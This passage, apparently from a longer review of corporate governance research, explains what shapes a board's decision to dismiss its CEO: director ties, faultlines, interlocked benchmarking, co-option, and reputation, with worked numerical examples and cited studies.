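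Directors who were more central in their network were more likely to dismiss the CEO. This effect was weaker where their network overlapped with the CEO's, especially when the overlap involved the most central directors. Central directors may act more readily because they hear more about the CEO from outside, know more people who could take over, or depend less on any one board seat. Predicting which side a director will take requires knowing whether the CEO shares the director's connections, as well as how many the director has.

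### Loyalty or better information

The main objection to this research is that a tie may give a director better information about the CEO. A connected board may keep its CEO after a bad year because it knows that the CEO is good.

Low turnover-performance sensitivity on a connected board is not enough to establish loyalty to the CEO. Suppose weak results appear 60% of the time under a bad CEO and 40% of the time under a good one. A director who knows nothing else about the CEO starts with a 50% chance that the CEO is bad and moves to 60% after weak results. Another director, who has worked with the CEO for twenty years, starts at 10% and moves only to 14%. Keeping the CEO is good judgement if the 10% rests on what the director saw over those years, but poor judgement if it rests on affection. In either case, researchers would see a board that hardly reacts to weak results.

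But a director who knows the CEO well should also recognise a bad one sooner, so ties that carried only information would lead to some earlier dismissals as well as some later ones. The large overall drop in dismissals that Nguyen found looks more like loyalty, unless connected CEOs are better on average. The result held when Nguyen controlled for CEO ability and for the better information that connected boards may have, but nobody has a direct measure of what a director knows, so the controls may not fully account for it. The French companies with closely connected boards were also more likely to underperform other companies than to outperform them, which would be unexpected if the boards were protecting talented CEOs.

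Hwang and Kim used a similar argument about pay. They found that the extra CEO pay associated with socially tied boards tended to be followed by worse operating performance. A company's complexity would not explain that, though it could explain the link between ties and pay without any favouritism, since a complicated company might need both a highly paid CEO and directors with the same specialised background.

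Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, came closest to an experiment. They studied S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2007 and used a narrower definition of a tie, which required shared experience:

- a current outside position at the same organisation, usually a seat on the same board
- a past employer in common
- attendance at the same school at the same time
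- active membership of the same club, charity or similar organisation

Companies that put the CEO's friends on the board may differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups would prove little. Fracassi and Tate therefore studied cases in which an independent director left the board because of death or the company's retirement age. They found 151 such exits by directors with a tie to the CEO and 816 by directors without one.

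The ratio of a company's value to the book value of its assets rose by roughly 10% between the year before a connected director left and two years after, compared with about 1% when an unconnected director left. If connected directors had mainly supplied useful information, their companies should have lost value without them. The gain came mostly at companies whose rules gave shareholders few rights, where a weak board would do the most harm.

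The evidence has two weak points. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and some of the gain came before the year of the exit. Fracassi and Tate think this early gain may reflect directors who had fallen ill and stopped taking part. Their test concerns company value, not dismissals. It supports the view that friends of the CEO monitor less, which would include being reluctant to fire the CEO.

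They found the same pattern in acquisitions, which CEOs often propose and boards have to approve. Companies with many ties between directors and the CEO made more acquisitions, and the average bid cost their shareholders $473 million, compared with about $119 million at other companies.

Zhu, in *Two Essays on Corporate Governance*, reports the opposite for CEOs who already had ties to the board when it hired them. These CEOs made better acquisitions than unconnected ones and did not receive larger initial pay packages. Zhu concludes that connected hiring reduces both the board's uncertainty about the candidate and the CEO's risk of dismissal. The two results may be compatible. A board choosing among strangers and one acquaintance gains a lot from what it knows about the acquaintance, but once a CEO has been in office for five years, every director has seen the CEO's work and the tie adds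 less information. Research surveyed in *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (2022) is consistent with this, finding that ties improve the advice boards give but weaken their monitoring.

*Protecting Your Friends* applies a similar test to the managers of company divisions, where the CEO rather than the board does the firing. Managers with a school, work or social connection to the CEO were about 40% less likely to leave in a way that looked forced. Departures were closely related to the division's performance among unconnected managers, but not among connected ones. Better information could explain a weaker relationship, as in the example above, but it is harder to see how it could remove the relationship altogether, since even a boss who knows a manager well should learn something from bad results.

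On balance, the evidence suggests that loyalty explains much of why there are fewer dismissals. Petrou and colleagues' finding about overlapping networks is consistent with either explanation, since directors who share the CEO's circle know the CEO better and also have more to lose by offending him or her.

### Measuring how a board divides

Individual directors can have ties to the CEO, and boards can also divide into groups. Researchers most often predict where a board will divide by looking for faultlines, an idea that Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1998. A board has a faultline when several attributes of its directors, such as age, sex and profession, divide it into the same groups. According to the theory, people who share several attributes are more likely to form a subgroup than people who share just one.

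For example, two boards of six directors might each have three men and three women, three members over 60 and three under, and three people from finance and three from engineering. The boards are equally diverse on each attribute taken separately.

| Director | Aligned board | Mixed board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, over 60, finance | Man, over 60, finance |
| 2 | Man, over 60, finance | Man, over 60, engineering |
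| 3 | Man, over 60, finance | Man, under 60, finance |
| 4 | Woman, under 60, engineering | Woman, under 60, engineering |
| 5 | Woman, under 60, engineering | Woman, under 60, finance |
| 6 | Woman, under 60, engineering | Woman, over 60, engineering |

Vandebeek, Voordeckers and colleagues, in *Knowledge management in boards of directors*, use a formula that the management researcher Shaw proposed in 2004:

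faultline strength = internal alignment × (1 − cross-subgroup alignment).

Internal alignment measures how similar members of a subgroup are on attributes other than the one that defines it. Cross-subgroup alignment measures the same similarity between members of different subgroups. Both range from 0 to 1. Shaw's calculation is more complex, but counting pairs of directors conveys the idea.

If the aligned board is divided by sex, internal alignment is 1 because any two directors of the same sex also match in age group and profession. Cross-subgroup alignment is 0 because no man matches any woman on either attribute. The strength is therefore 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, the maximum.

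The mixed board has six same-sex pairs. Checking each pair on age and profession gives 12 comparisons, of which four match, so internal alignment is 4/12, or 0.33. The nine pairs of one man and one woman give 18 comparisons, of which eight match, so cross-subgroup alignment is 0.44. The strength is 0.33 × (1 − 0.44), or about 0.19. Dividing either board by age or profession instead of sex gives the same result.

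A single appointment can change the figure considerably. If one of the three women on the aligned board came from finance, the strength of the division by sex would fall from 1 to 0.69. Real boards are rarely so neatly divided. On the full version of the measure, boards of Belgian listed companies averaged 0.13 for age and sex, and 0.17 for job-related attributes such as education and time on the board.

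On the aligned board, each subgroup has three votes. Removal takes four if all six directors attend, so at least one director has to vote with the other subgroup. Faultline theory implies that this is harder than it would be on the mixed board, where any director who doubts the chief executive has something in common with most of the others.

Researchers use at least ten measures of faultlines. *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity*, a review of 35 studies of boards and top management teams, reports that the most popular measure can detect only two subgroups. A newer one can detect any number and identify the members of each. The review also cites evidence that teams of more than six people have weaker faultlines on average than smaller teams. Most listed companies' boards have nine to eleven members, so a board of five or six may divide more sharply than the boards in these studies. The evidence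 from boards themselves is less clear, because one study found the strongest faultlines on both small and large boards.

All these calculations describe a dormant faultline, a potential division that the directors may never have noticed. It becomes active when they start to see themselves as belonging to different camps, which usually requires a trigger. A proposal to fire the CEO seems a likely trigger, but researchers cannot tell from biographies whether directors perceived a division, and 27 of the 35 studies used only archival data.

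In one board study in the review, Veltrop and colleagues surveyed the directors themselves, on pension fund boards whose members represent different interest groups. Where directors from different groups also differed demographically, they were more aware of subgroups on the board. They also rated their boards as less effective, and their funds performed worse financially. The effect was weaker on boards that regularly discussed how they worked together. Pension fund boards differ from company boards in many ways, but they resemble any board whose seats are divided among different constituencies.

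### Which divisions protect a chief executive

Van Peteghem and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Diversity*, applied faultline theory to the boards of American listed companies and found that faultlines weakened the link between poor performance and dismissal. Their measure combined attributes such as age and sex with job-related ones, which made the result hard to interpret. Vandebeek, Voordeckers and colleagues (2021), in *Corporate performance and CEO dismissal*, argue that the two kinds of attribute should have different effects. Age, sex and family are part of people's social identity, and subgroups that form around them compete with the board for directors' loyalty. Differences in education and experience mainly affect what each director knows.

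Vandebeek and colleagues tested the first half of this argument on Belgian listed companies from 2006 to 2014, using faultlines based on age, sex and membership of the family behind the company. Poor performance raised the chance of the chief executive's dismissal significantly less on boards with these faultlines than on other boards. The faultlines weakened the link between poor performance and dismissal more on boards that did not evaluate their own work and on those with more committees. The researchers suggest that evaluation reminds directors of their common task, while committees divide them further.

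Large shareholders control many companies in continental Europe, which limits how well the finding generalizes. A family subgroup on a Belgian board may protect a CEO because its members feel close to each other, or because they hold the shares. The result seems more relevant to companies with a dominant founder or owner than to a typical large American company.

Shin and You (2023), in *Faults and Faultlines*, tested demographic and job-related faultlines separately. Demographic faultlines weakened the link between performance and dismissal, as in Belgium, but job-related faultlines strengthened it. A board that divides into, say, three accountants and three scientists may therefore hold its CEO to a stricter standard than a board without clear subgroups.

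One reason may be that a small group of like-minded experts makes it safer to speak. The Belgian researchers who studied knowledge on boards suggest that a new director may feel more secure asking hard questions alongside other new directors. In terms of Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, such a director is more confident of having allies. But the benefits may require a clear division between subgroups. In the Belgian data, return on assets was lowest when a board's job-related faultlines were moderate, at a strength of about 0.20, and higher when they were weaker or stronger. The researchers argue that blurred subgroups leave directors unsure who knows what and without firm support from anyone.

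The reliability of Shin and You's result depends on whether directors' attributes sort into distinct types of division as cleanly as the theory assumes. *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity* warns that researchers cannot tell from archives whether directors experience a division as one of identity, knowledge or power. Three directors who joined in the same year may have similar knowledge of the company and may also be friends. The review adds that 16 of the 17 board studies it covers did not separate independent directors from executives. A subgroup of executives who report to the CEO would protect him or her for reasons that have little to do with identity.

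The studies so far measure how sharply a board divides but not which side the CEO is on. *Can powerful allies protect the CEO against performance declines?* (You, Shin and Chung, 2023) identified the directors who shared social identities with the CEO on S&P 500 boards from 1998 to 2018, and assessed how powerful that subgroup was. CEOs with a powerful subgroup faced a lower risk of dismissal. The protection was greater when the company's performance declined, which is when shareholders would most want the board to be free to act.

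According to the Strategic Management Society, which publishes the journal the study appeared in, boards often contain two, three or even four subgroups. A subgroup around the CEO made no significant difference to the board's decisions unless it was large enough, and its members powerful enough, to influence the other directors. Two friends on a board of nine, for example, cannot outvote the other seven.

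You et al. think that an attack on the CEO makes the subgroup feel threatened. Its members fear losing an ally and any favours the relationship brought, so they unite to defend the CEO. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, weak results encourage directors who doubt the CEO. But if You et al. are right, weak results may also unite the CEO's defenders on a divided board, and a doubter can then no longer assume that everyone will read the results in the same way.

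A CEO's subgroup also seems to matter for decisions less drastic than dismissal. *On the Right Side of the Faultline* (2025) links CEO pay to the make-up of the board's identity-based subgroups, and the relationship is stronger where the CEO and the directors have served together longer.

None of the faultline studies deals with the information objection as directly as Fracassi and Tate did. Directors of the same age and background as the CEO may understand the CEO better, and a subgroup that defends the CEO after a bad year may be right. Shin and You's contrast between the two kinds of faultline is slight evidence against this explanation. If subgroups protected CEOs because they were well informed, one might expect job-related divisions to protect them, but those divisions had the opposite effect.

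### Directors who compare the CEO with other chief executives

Directors can also disagree about a CEO without any loyalty or subgroup, because they compare the company with different companies. Many directors sit on several boards, which creates interlocks, or links between companies that share a director. In *Interlocked Benchmarking*, Chen, Duchin and Fich (2025) propose that directors judge each CEO against the other companies they serve.

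Suppose a company's shares return 5% in a year. One of its directors also sits on the boards of two companies that returned 12% and 20%, while another sits on the boards of two that returned 2% and −8%. Both directors have read the same board papers, but the company is the worst performer of the three the first director serves and the best of the three the second serves.

Chen and colleagues collected data on 2,590 American companies from 1997 to 2019, including 586 chief executive departures classified as forced under Parrino's rules. For each company and year, they calculated the share of independent directors for whom that company was the worst performer among the companies they served as directors. The share averaged about 18%.

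A rise of one standard deviation in this share, a typical difference between companies, was associated with an increase of 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points in the chance of a forced departure, or about a third of the average chance of 2.5% a year. This is roughly half the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the company's stock returns. The estimates control for the company's returns, profits and industry. The pattern also held among companies that had outperformed their industry, but was less than half as large.

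The share mattered only for directors on the committees that monitor management (audit, pay, nominations and governance). There was no significant effect on other directors' rankings. A director's opinion of the CEO may therefore count for more or less depending on which committees the director sits on.

Attendance records are the only evidence of individual behaviour in any of this research. Directors were 0.6 percentage points less likely to miss more than a quarter of a board's meetings if the company was the worst performer of those they served, a drop equal to about half the usual rate. They were about 0.5 points more likely to do so if it was the best. The comparison is between directors of the same company in the same year, so the company's own troubles cannot explain the difference. Directors evidently pay different amounts of attention to the same CEO. That they also reach different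 verdicts is an inference, because a dismissal is a single event for the whole board. Chen and colleagues write that a director is more likely to dismiss the CEO of his or her worst company, but they observed only dismissals by the board as a whole.

Interlocks are not random. Companies that share directors may also share customers, suppliers or hidden problems, so a poor ranking might reveal something real about the CEO's company. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed companies after a director had left, focusing on 409 directors who died, fell ill, or gave up all their board seats at 65 or older. They kept ranking each company against the departed director's other companies, as if the director had stayed.

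While these directors served, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share who ranked the company worst went with a 0.8 to 1.0 percentage point higher chance of dismissal. After they left, the effect was not statistically different from zero, and the difference between the two periods was significant. If the ranking reflected real links between the companies, it should have kept predicting dismissals after the directors left. This is good evidence that the director's presence mattered and not just the companies' circumstances.

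Two other tests support this finding. Chen and colleagues gave each company the ranking of another company of similar size in the same industry, repeated this 1,000 times, and found that the effect disappeared. They also used the 2008 financial crisis, when bank shares fell much further than others. A manufacturer whose director also sat on a bank's board then looked good by comparison. Companies with such directors dismissed fewer CEOs after the crisis than similar companies without them. The estimated drop was about as large as the average dismissal rate, so its exact size deserves some caution. But there was no such pattern after the dot-com crash, which did not hit banks in the same way.

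It is unclear whether these comparisons help directors judge a CEO. American antitrust law forbids a person to sit on the boards of competing companies, so a director's other companies are usually in different businesses, which makes them a poor basis for comparison. Chen and colleagues believe that directors use the comparison as a mental shortcut, because the effect was stronger among directors with many board seats and at companies whose performance was hard to predict. That evidence is ambiguous, because a careful director would also rely more on outside comparisons when the company's own results are uninformative.

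Where at least half of the independent directors had ranked the company worst, companies that fired their CEO went on to do worse than similar companies that kept theirs. After adjusting for market movements, share prices fell by 3.4% around the announcement of a dismissal at these companies, compared with 1.0% where less than a quarter of the independent directors had ranked the company worst. Hidden problems might have caused the same decline whatever the board did. Chen and colleagues calculate that such hidden factors would have to be more than 4.6 times as influential as the ones they measured to explain the fall in profitability.

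The method needs share prices for every company on whose board a director serves, so it doesn't work for private companies or nonprofits. Their directors presumably make comparisons too, and without share prices they may differ even more in what they compare the CEO with.

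## Directors appointed under the sitting chief executive

Friendships and subgroups depend on who sits on the board, and chief executives influence that too. Formally, a nominating committee proposes candidates and shareholders elect them, but Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) point out in *Co-opted Boards* that the CEO at least approves the list and that shareholders almost always elect the candidates on it. In 1998, about 54% of the companies they studied either had the CEO on the nominating committee or had no such committee. Stock-exchange rules later required independent committees, and by 2010 the figure was 1.9%. An independent committee can still ask the CEO for names, and presumably few recruit someone the CEO objects to.

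### How success buys influence

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board that the CEO helps to choose can still supervise the CEO. In their answer, a CEO gains influence over appointments by performing well. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe the model in roughly these steps:

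1. The company does well or badly, and the directors revise their opinion of the CEO's ability.
2. They either hire a replacement or bargain with the CEO over pay and the make-up of the board.
3. The resulting board decides whether to investigate the CEO further, which costs its members effort. The more independent they are, the more likely they are to do it.
4. If they learn something bad enough, they replace the CEO.
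5. The company earns its final profits, which depend on the ability of whoever is then in charge.

The CEO wants a less independent board because further investigation can only increase the risk of dismissal. A CEO with good results is hard to replace and so can bargain for a less independent board. The directors would rather give up some independence than offer more pay. They start with the level of independence they consider best, so a small reduction does little harm, while every extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar.

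Suppose that reducing the board's monitoring by a fraction d costs the directors' side $10 million × d² and is worth $5 million × d to the CEO. A 10% reduction then costs the directors' side $100,000 and is worth $500,000 to the CEO, so it is a much cheaper concession than a $500,000 pay rise. Each further reduction of the same size costs more than the one before, and beyond 25% it is cheaper to raise the CEO's pay than to reduce monitoring further.

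In this model, weak monitoring is a reasonable concession to a CEO who has probably earned it. A board full of the CEO's appointees may therefore keep the CEO after a bad year because of earlier good years rather than out of loyalty.

Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, tested the model on more than 87,000 company-years from 1918 to 2011, following the same companies through several CEOs. As the model predicts, boards became more independent when a new CEO arrived and less so as the CEO stayed, especially after good results. But independence fell by only about 0.14 percentage points for each year of a CEO's tenure. At that rate, a board of ten would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with a non-independent one. The decline disappeared after 2002, when the exchanges began to require independent majorities. Long-serving CEOs became more likely to chair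 the board instead, which may be another way of reducing monitoring.

Share prices did about 3% better after the sudden deaths of founders, long-serving CEOs and CEOs who also chaired the board than after those of less powerful CEOs. The model also has trouble explaining this, because if power comes from ability, investors should regret losing a powerful CEO. Graham and colleagues conclude that bargaining influences how boards change but is not the main factor.

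Their measure of independence may have missed much of the CEO's influence. It excludes current and former executives and anyone who shares the CEO's surname. A new director whom the CEO picked from outside the company counts as independent, just like the director he or she replaced. About a third of directors changed when a new CEO took over, but the balance between independent and other directors hardly changed. Liu (2010), in *The Role of Networks in the CEO and Director Labor Market*, examined who left and who joined, and found that new CEOs reshaped their boards in their first years, before they had much of a record to bargain with. Outside directors who had worked at the same companies as the CEO were more likely to stay, and when directors without such ties left, directors with ties tended to join.

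### Counting the directors who joined later

Coles, Daniel and Naveen therefore classified directors by when they joined. They call a director co-opted if he or she joined the board after the present CEO took office, whether or not the director is formally independent. Their main measures are:

co-option = co-opted directors / all directors

tenure-weighted co-option = total years on the board of co-opted directors / total years on the board of all directors

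non-co-opted independence = independent directors who were on the board before the CEO took office / all directors

The second measure assumes that directors gain influence as they serve longer. The third counts the directors who seem most likely to judge the CEO freely.

Consider a board of seven whose CEO took office six years ago, after two years on the board as finance chief.

| Director | Years on the board | Independent? | Co-opted? |
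|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8 | No | No |
| A | 14 | Yes | No |
| B | 10 | Yes | No |
| C | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| E (present finance chief) | 2 | No | Yes |
| F | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Four of the seven directors are co-opted, so co-option is 4/7, or 0.57. The seven have served a total of 44 years, and the four co-opted directors served 12 of those, so tenure-weighted co-option is 12/44, or 0.27. Only A and B are independent and joined before the CEO took office, so non-co-opted independence is 2/7, or 0.29.

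If A retires and another independent director takes the seat, five of the seven directors are still independent, so a shareholder who checked only that number would notice no change. But co-option rises to 0.71, tenure-weighted co-option rises to 0.40, and non-co-opted independence falls to 0.14.

Coles and colleagues calculated these measures for S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, independent directors held 69% of seats, but nearly half of directors had joined under the sitting CEO (average co-option was 0.47). Non-co-opted independence averaged 0.35 according to the paper's text and 0.34 according to its summary statistics.

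They then estimated how co-option changes the link between a company's share returns, relative to the market, and the chance that the CEO is forced out. A rise of one standard deviation in co-option, equivalent to about three seats on an average board, weakened that link by almost two-thirds.

Their coefficients imply that when a company's shares trail the market by 50 percentage points in a year, the odds of a forced departure are multiplied by about 2.9 if the board has no co-opted directors. The multiplier is 1.8 at average co-option and 1.3 at one standard deviation above average. On a fully co-opted board it is 1.07, so the odds barely change.

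The overall share of independent directors had no significant effect on the link between performance and dismissal. Coles and colleagues think this is because the usual figure mixes two kinds of independent director. The link was weaker on boards with a larger share of independent directors who had joined under the CEO, and stronger on boards with a larger share who had joined earlier. This may explain why decades of research on board independence produced weak and mixed results. More co-opted boards also paid their CEOs more, by about 7% for each standard deviation of co-option.

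### A test from the 2002 listing rules

Co-option might result from something else, such as a CEO's good reputation. Coles and colleagues therefore needed a rise in co-option that the companies had not chosen, and found one in the 2002 rules that required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies without a majority generally complied by adding independent directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the sitting CEO. For example, if a board of nine with four independent directors and three co-opted ones added two independents, its independent share would rise from 44% to 55% and its co-opted share from 33% to 45%.

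Other reforms that took effect at about the same time, including compulsory meetings without management, also affected companies that already complied. To remove the influence of these reforms, Coles and colleagues measured how the effect of co-option had changed at those companies and subtracted that change from the result for the others. The resulting estimate had the same sign as the original and was more than four times as large, but it was very imprecise and significant only at the 10% level.

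The test supports a causal effect but does not prove one. It assumes that the other reforms affected both groups of companies equally, but the companies that had to change started with less independent boards and may have reacted differently. The large estimate is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### Objections to the result

Coles and colleagues count every departure before the age of 60 as forced, which is one of the cruder proxies for dismissal. They accept that this is approximate, but departures may not fit any yes-or-no rule. Stanford GSB's *Many Companies Aren’t Prepared to Replace Underperforming CEOs* describes research that scored departures by how forced they looked. It found that 29% scored high, 23% scored low, and almost half fell in between.

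The age rule could also have produced part of the main result. When a company's shares merely match the market, a rise of one standard deviation in co-option multiplies the estimated odds of a "forced" departure by about 3.4. If co-opted boards simply protected their CEOs, the odds should fall. Timing is probably one reason they rise, since co-option drops when a new CEO arrives and then climbs until that CEO leaves. Another may be that CEOs with highly co-opted boards have usually served for a long time, and some will choose to leave in their late fifties for reasons that have little to do with last year's share price. Counting these exits as dismissals would make co-opted boards look insensitive to performance even if they fired failing CEOs as readily as other boards do.

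*Luck and CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) reports that poor share performance is linked to forced turnover, however researchers define it. This finding does not show that co-option weakens the link under every definition.

Co-option also rises with a CEO's time in office, so it may stand in for other kinds of power that grow with tenure. Coles and colleagues ran three checks on this:

- They included tenure in all their estimates.
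- They replaced co-option with the part of it that tenure does not predict. If boards usually reach 0.50 after six years, for instance, the invented board's 0.57 counts as 0.07. The results were similar, but the basic version of this measure lost its statistical significance when they also let other features of the board affect the link.
- They dropped co-option and used tenure alone. Tenure had no effect on pay or investment, which suggests that co-option captures something different. But it weakened the link between performance and dismissal much as co-option had.

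The evidence that co-option has an effect beyond that of the chief executive's tenure is weaker for dismissals than for pay. Inexperience on co-opted boards does not appear to explain the link, because directors' average time on the board did not affect it.

*Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of later work, cites a 2019 study by Chen and co-authors (a different paper from *Interlocked Benchmarking*) which found that co-opted directors make dismissal less likely. According to the review, researchers disagree about whether this is harmful. Some believe that co-opted directors let CEOs take advantage of shareholders, while others believe that they free CEOs from short-term pressure, letting them invest in projects that take years to pay off. Coles and colleagues had some preliminary evidence for the second view at companies that depend heavily on specialised knowledge.

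Co-option also records only when a director joined, so a director whom an activist investor forced on the CEO would still count as co-opted. A CEO might even welcome a hostile director. In Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino's *Deadlock on the Board*, directors who all dislike the present policy may keep it because they fear disagreeing later about what is best. Two directors who agree that the CEO is poor may each hesitate to accept the other's candidate, because that candidate could be just as hard to remove. A CEO can exploit this by appointing directors who will not agree with each other, including some who are biased against him or her. Co-option would then protect the CEO even though the directors were not loyal.

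### Founders

The co-option measure is least useful for a founder who has always been CEO. Almost everyone else on the board joined later, so co-option is close to 1 by construction and non-co-opted independence is close to 0. On a seven-member board with a founder who counts as an original director, co-option is 6/7, or 0.86, once the board is full. The value is the same whether investors appointed the other six directors to keep the founder in check or the founder chose them from among friends. Adjusting for tenure does not solve the problem, because the two boards differ in who selected the directors.

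Allegro's board would probably have scored near the maximum, since the four directors who voted out its founder had presumably all joined under him. Nvidia's board would score about the same, since all its members joined under its founder-CEO.

For a founder's board, it would be more informative to record who nominated each director, who can remove them, and whether the founder could block either decision. Coles and colleagues' data do not include this information. Their main estimates compare each company with itself over time, so a company that has had only its founder as CEO contributes little to a result about changes in co-option.

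### When the person who appointed a director leaves

Individual directors' behaviour is easier to observe in China, where listed companies must disclose an independent director's dissent, meaning a recorded objection to a proposal. In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2013, journal version 2016), Ma and Khanna used these disclosures to study when independent directors dissent. They looked at each director's relationship with the chair who had appointed him or her, because the chair is usually the most powerful person on a Chinese board.

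Directors were more likely to dissent once that chair had left the board, and in the last 60 days before the chair or the director left. These 60-day periods made up 4% of the average independent director's time on the board but contained 27% of all dissents. Dissent was therefore about nine times as frequent per day as during the rest of a director's service.

A director who is about to leave has less to lose by dissenting, which fits the penalty for dissent in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model. Fear of punishment is a less complete explanation for the increase in dissent after the chair leaves, because the next chair can presumably punish dissenters too. The increase suggests that directors had also felt some obligation to the chair who appointed them.

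Trouble at the company, such as a scandal, might produce the same pattern by driving out the chair and provoking objections within a few weeks. The estimates account for company and board characteristics but cannot account for problems known only to insiders. But the Communist Party regularly moves the chairs of state-owned companies to other boards, and independent directors have to leave after six years. These routine departures are less likely to result from trouble.

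Directors who dissented were more likely to stop holding directorships altogether, a loss that Ma and Khanna put at more than 10% of annual income. They seldom criticised management openly and tended to give mild, subjective reasons. Directors with foreign experience dissented more often, but accountants, lawyers and academics were not significantly more outspoken than others. If professional training made directors independent-minded, these three groups should have been more outspoken.

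These dissents concerned board proposals in general, and voting to remove a chief executive is a much bigger step. Chinese companies must also publish any dissent, which gives them a particular reason to settle disagreements before a vote. Ma and Khanna therefore suspect that directors elsewhere dissent more than the Chinese figures suggest. The effect of the appointing chair's departure applies only indirectly to a sitting CEO, and would matter most where a former chair, rather than the CEO, had recruited the director.

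### Directors who chose the chief executive

Directors who joined before the CEO owe the CEO less, but they usually made the appointment, and firing the CEO may look like an admission that they chose badly. Dow (2013) models this in *Boards, CEO entrenchment, and the cost of capital*. In the model, investors do not know how good a board is. If it replaces the CEO, they think less of its judgement and charge the company more for new capital. Boards therefore keep some CEOs they should replace, even though the CEO has no power over them and they want what is best for the company.

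For example, suppose half of all boards are skilled and pick a good CEO 80% of the time, while the rest do so 50% of the time. Suppose also that every board eventually discovers a bad CEO. If all boards then fired bad CEOs, investors would lower their estimate of the chance that a board is skilled from 50% to 29% after a firing, and raise it to 62% if there was none. A board with a bad CEO can therefore look skilled by keeping the CEO, which helps most when the company is about to raise a lot of money. In Dow's model, the problem is smaller where existing assets are large relative to new investment opportunities, and it disappears under private ownership.

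This kind of reluctance should be strong when the outgoing CEO was an interim. Boards usually appoint an interim CEO to gain time for a careful search, so they look especially bad if the permanent successor fails. Langan (2026), in *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs?*, found that boards were less likely to remove such successors early for poor performance than successors to permanent CEOs.

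Fear for the company's value seems to explain the directors' caution better than embarrassment does. According to Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership*, directors with more shares in the company were even more cautious. They had some reason to be, because early removals tended to precede a fall in market performance. The removals did not necessarily cause the fall, since a reluctant board will probably act only when the company is in serious trouble.

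Langan's result about shareholdings seems to conflict with Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's prediction that directors with more shares fire bad CEOs more readily. Both may be right if directors with money at stake do whatever they think will protect it. After a long and disruptive succession, they may protect it by giving a weak CEO more time. Neither Dow's model nor Langan's study offers much support for the simpler idea that directors keep a CEO to avoid embarrassment.

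### Who is likelier to switch

Coles and colleagues describe the independent directors in their third measure as the ones who hired the CEO. Boards with many of these directors reacted more to poor performance, whereas they should have reacted less if an unwillingness to admit mistakes were the stronger influence. Directors who chose the CEO are therefore probably more likely to turn against the CEO after bad results than directors who arrived later. The evidence compares whole boards, so it cannot show how much more likely they are, or whether they were the first to turn against the CEO.

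An exception may be the first year or two, when almost all the directors helped choose the CEO and another change would be most disruptive. By the time those directors are ready to dismiss the CEO, several of them may have retired. On the invented board, A and B are the only remaining independent directors who joined before the CEO. If all seven directors attend, removing the CEO takes four votes, so A and B need two of the four co-opted directors, one of whom reports to the CEO.

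On such a board, directors who are less inclined to switch sides hold the deciding votes. The Chinese evidence suggests that A and B should first approach anyone who is about to leave the board, or who was originally sponsored by a chair who has since left. A co-opted director also has a selfish reason to listen, since directors close to a dismissed CEO can lose shareholders' votes afterwards. F, who joined a year ago, may owe the seat to the CEO but has had little time to become the CEO's friend.

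## How reputation affects a director's choice of side

A director deciding whether to turn against the CEO may also be thinking about other boards. Most independent directors want to keep the seats they hold, and some want better ones. Their chances of doing either can depend on what people in business hear about their conduct.

Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that concern for their reputations gives independent directors a reason to monitor well. These directors own few shares and earn fairly little from each board, so they would otherwise gain little by confronting management. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, quote Fama and Jensen's claim that outside directors have "incentives to develop reputations as experts in decision control", which means approving and supervising what managers propose. If Fama and Jensen are right, a director who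 helps to remove a failing CEO should receive more offers of board seats afterwards.

### Tough and friendly reputations

The argument assumes that whoever fills board seats wants vigilant directors. A 2016 model by Doron Levit and Nadya Malenko also includes companies where managers control appointments and prefer friendly directors. A reputation for opposing management can then help or hurt a director, depending on which kind of company is more common.

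Suppose that if shareholders controlled appointments at every company, a tough reputation would bring a director $100,000 in future fees and a friendly one $20,000. If managers controlled all appointments, the amounts would be reversed. The table shows what each reputation is worth when shareholders control appointments at some companies and managers control them at the rest.

| Companies where managers control appointments | Value of a tough reputation | Value of a friendly reputation | Gain from opposing the CEO |
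|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 75% | $40,000 | $80,000 | −$40,000 |

The table leaves out the director's current seat. If opposing the CEO also meant an expected loss of $30,000 in fees from that seat, it would pay only where managers controlled appointments at fewer than about 31% of companies.

In Levit and Malenko's model, demand for tough directors reinforces itself, because they make boards more independent of management and independent boards look for more tough directors. The same is true of demand for friendly directors, who leave control with managers who then look for more friendly directors. Directors' concern for their reputation therefore improves governance where it is already strong and worsens it where it is weak.

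Reputation could change the outcome in the earlier example from Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, where five directors stayed silent because each was 75% sure of a majority but needed to be 80% sure. Suppose that opposing a CEO who survives also brought each of them an expected $25,000 in offers from other boards. Their expected penalty would fall from $80,000 to $55,000, each would need to be only 73% sure, and all five would speak. In a market that prefers directors who are friendly to CEOs, the penalty would rise.

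### Recorded votes in China

Jiang and colleagues tested these ideas using the dissents that Chinese listed companies must disclose. They collected 859 board proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted no. Such dissent occurred at only about 0.6% of board meetings, and most of these proposals had a single dissenter.

Comparing boards with and without dissent would be misleading, because managers who face tough directors may avoid making dubious proposals. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared independent directors who voted on the same proposal. These directors also share the same company and board, so only differences between them can explain why one objected and another did not. This method works only where the independent directors disagreed, which they did on 721 proposals. The results provide no evidence about boards where nobody ever objects.

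On the proposals that split them, independent directors dissented 34% of the time. Several characteristics changed that figure:

- A director who was ten years older was 2.8 percentage points less likely to dissent.
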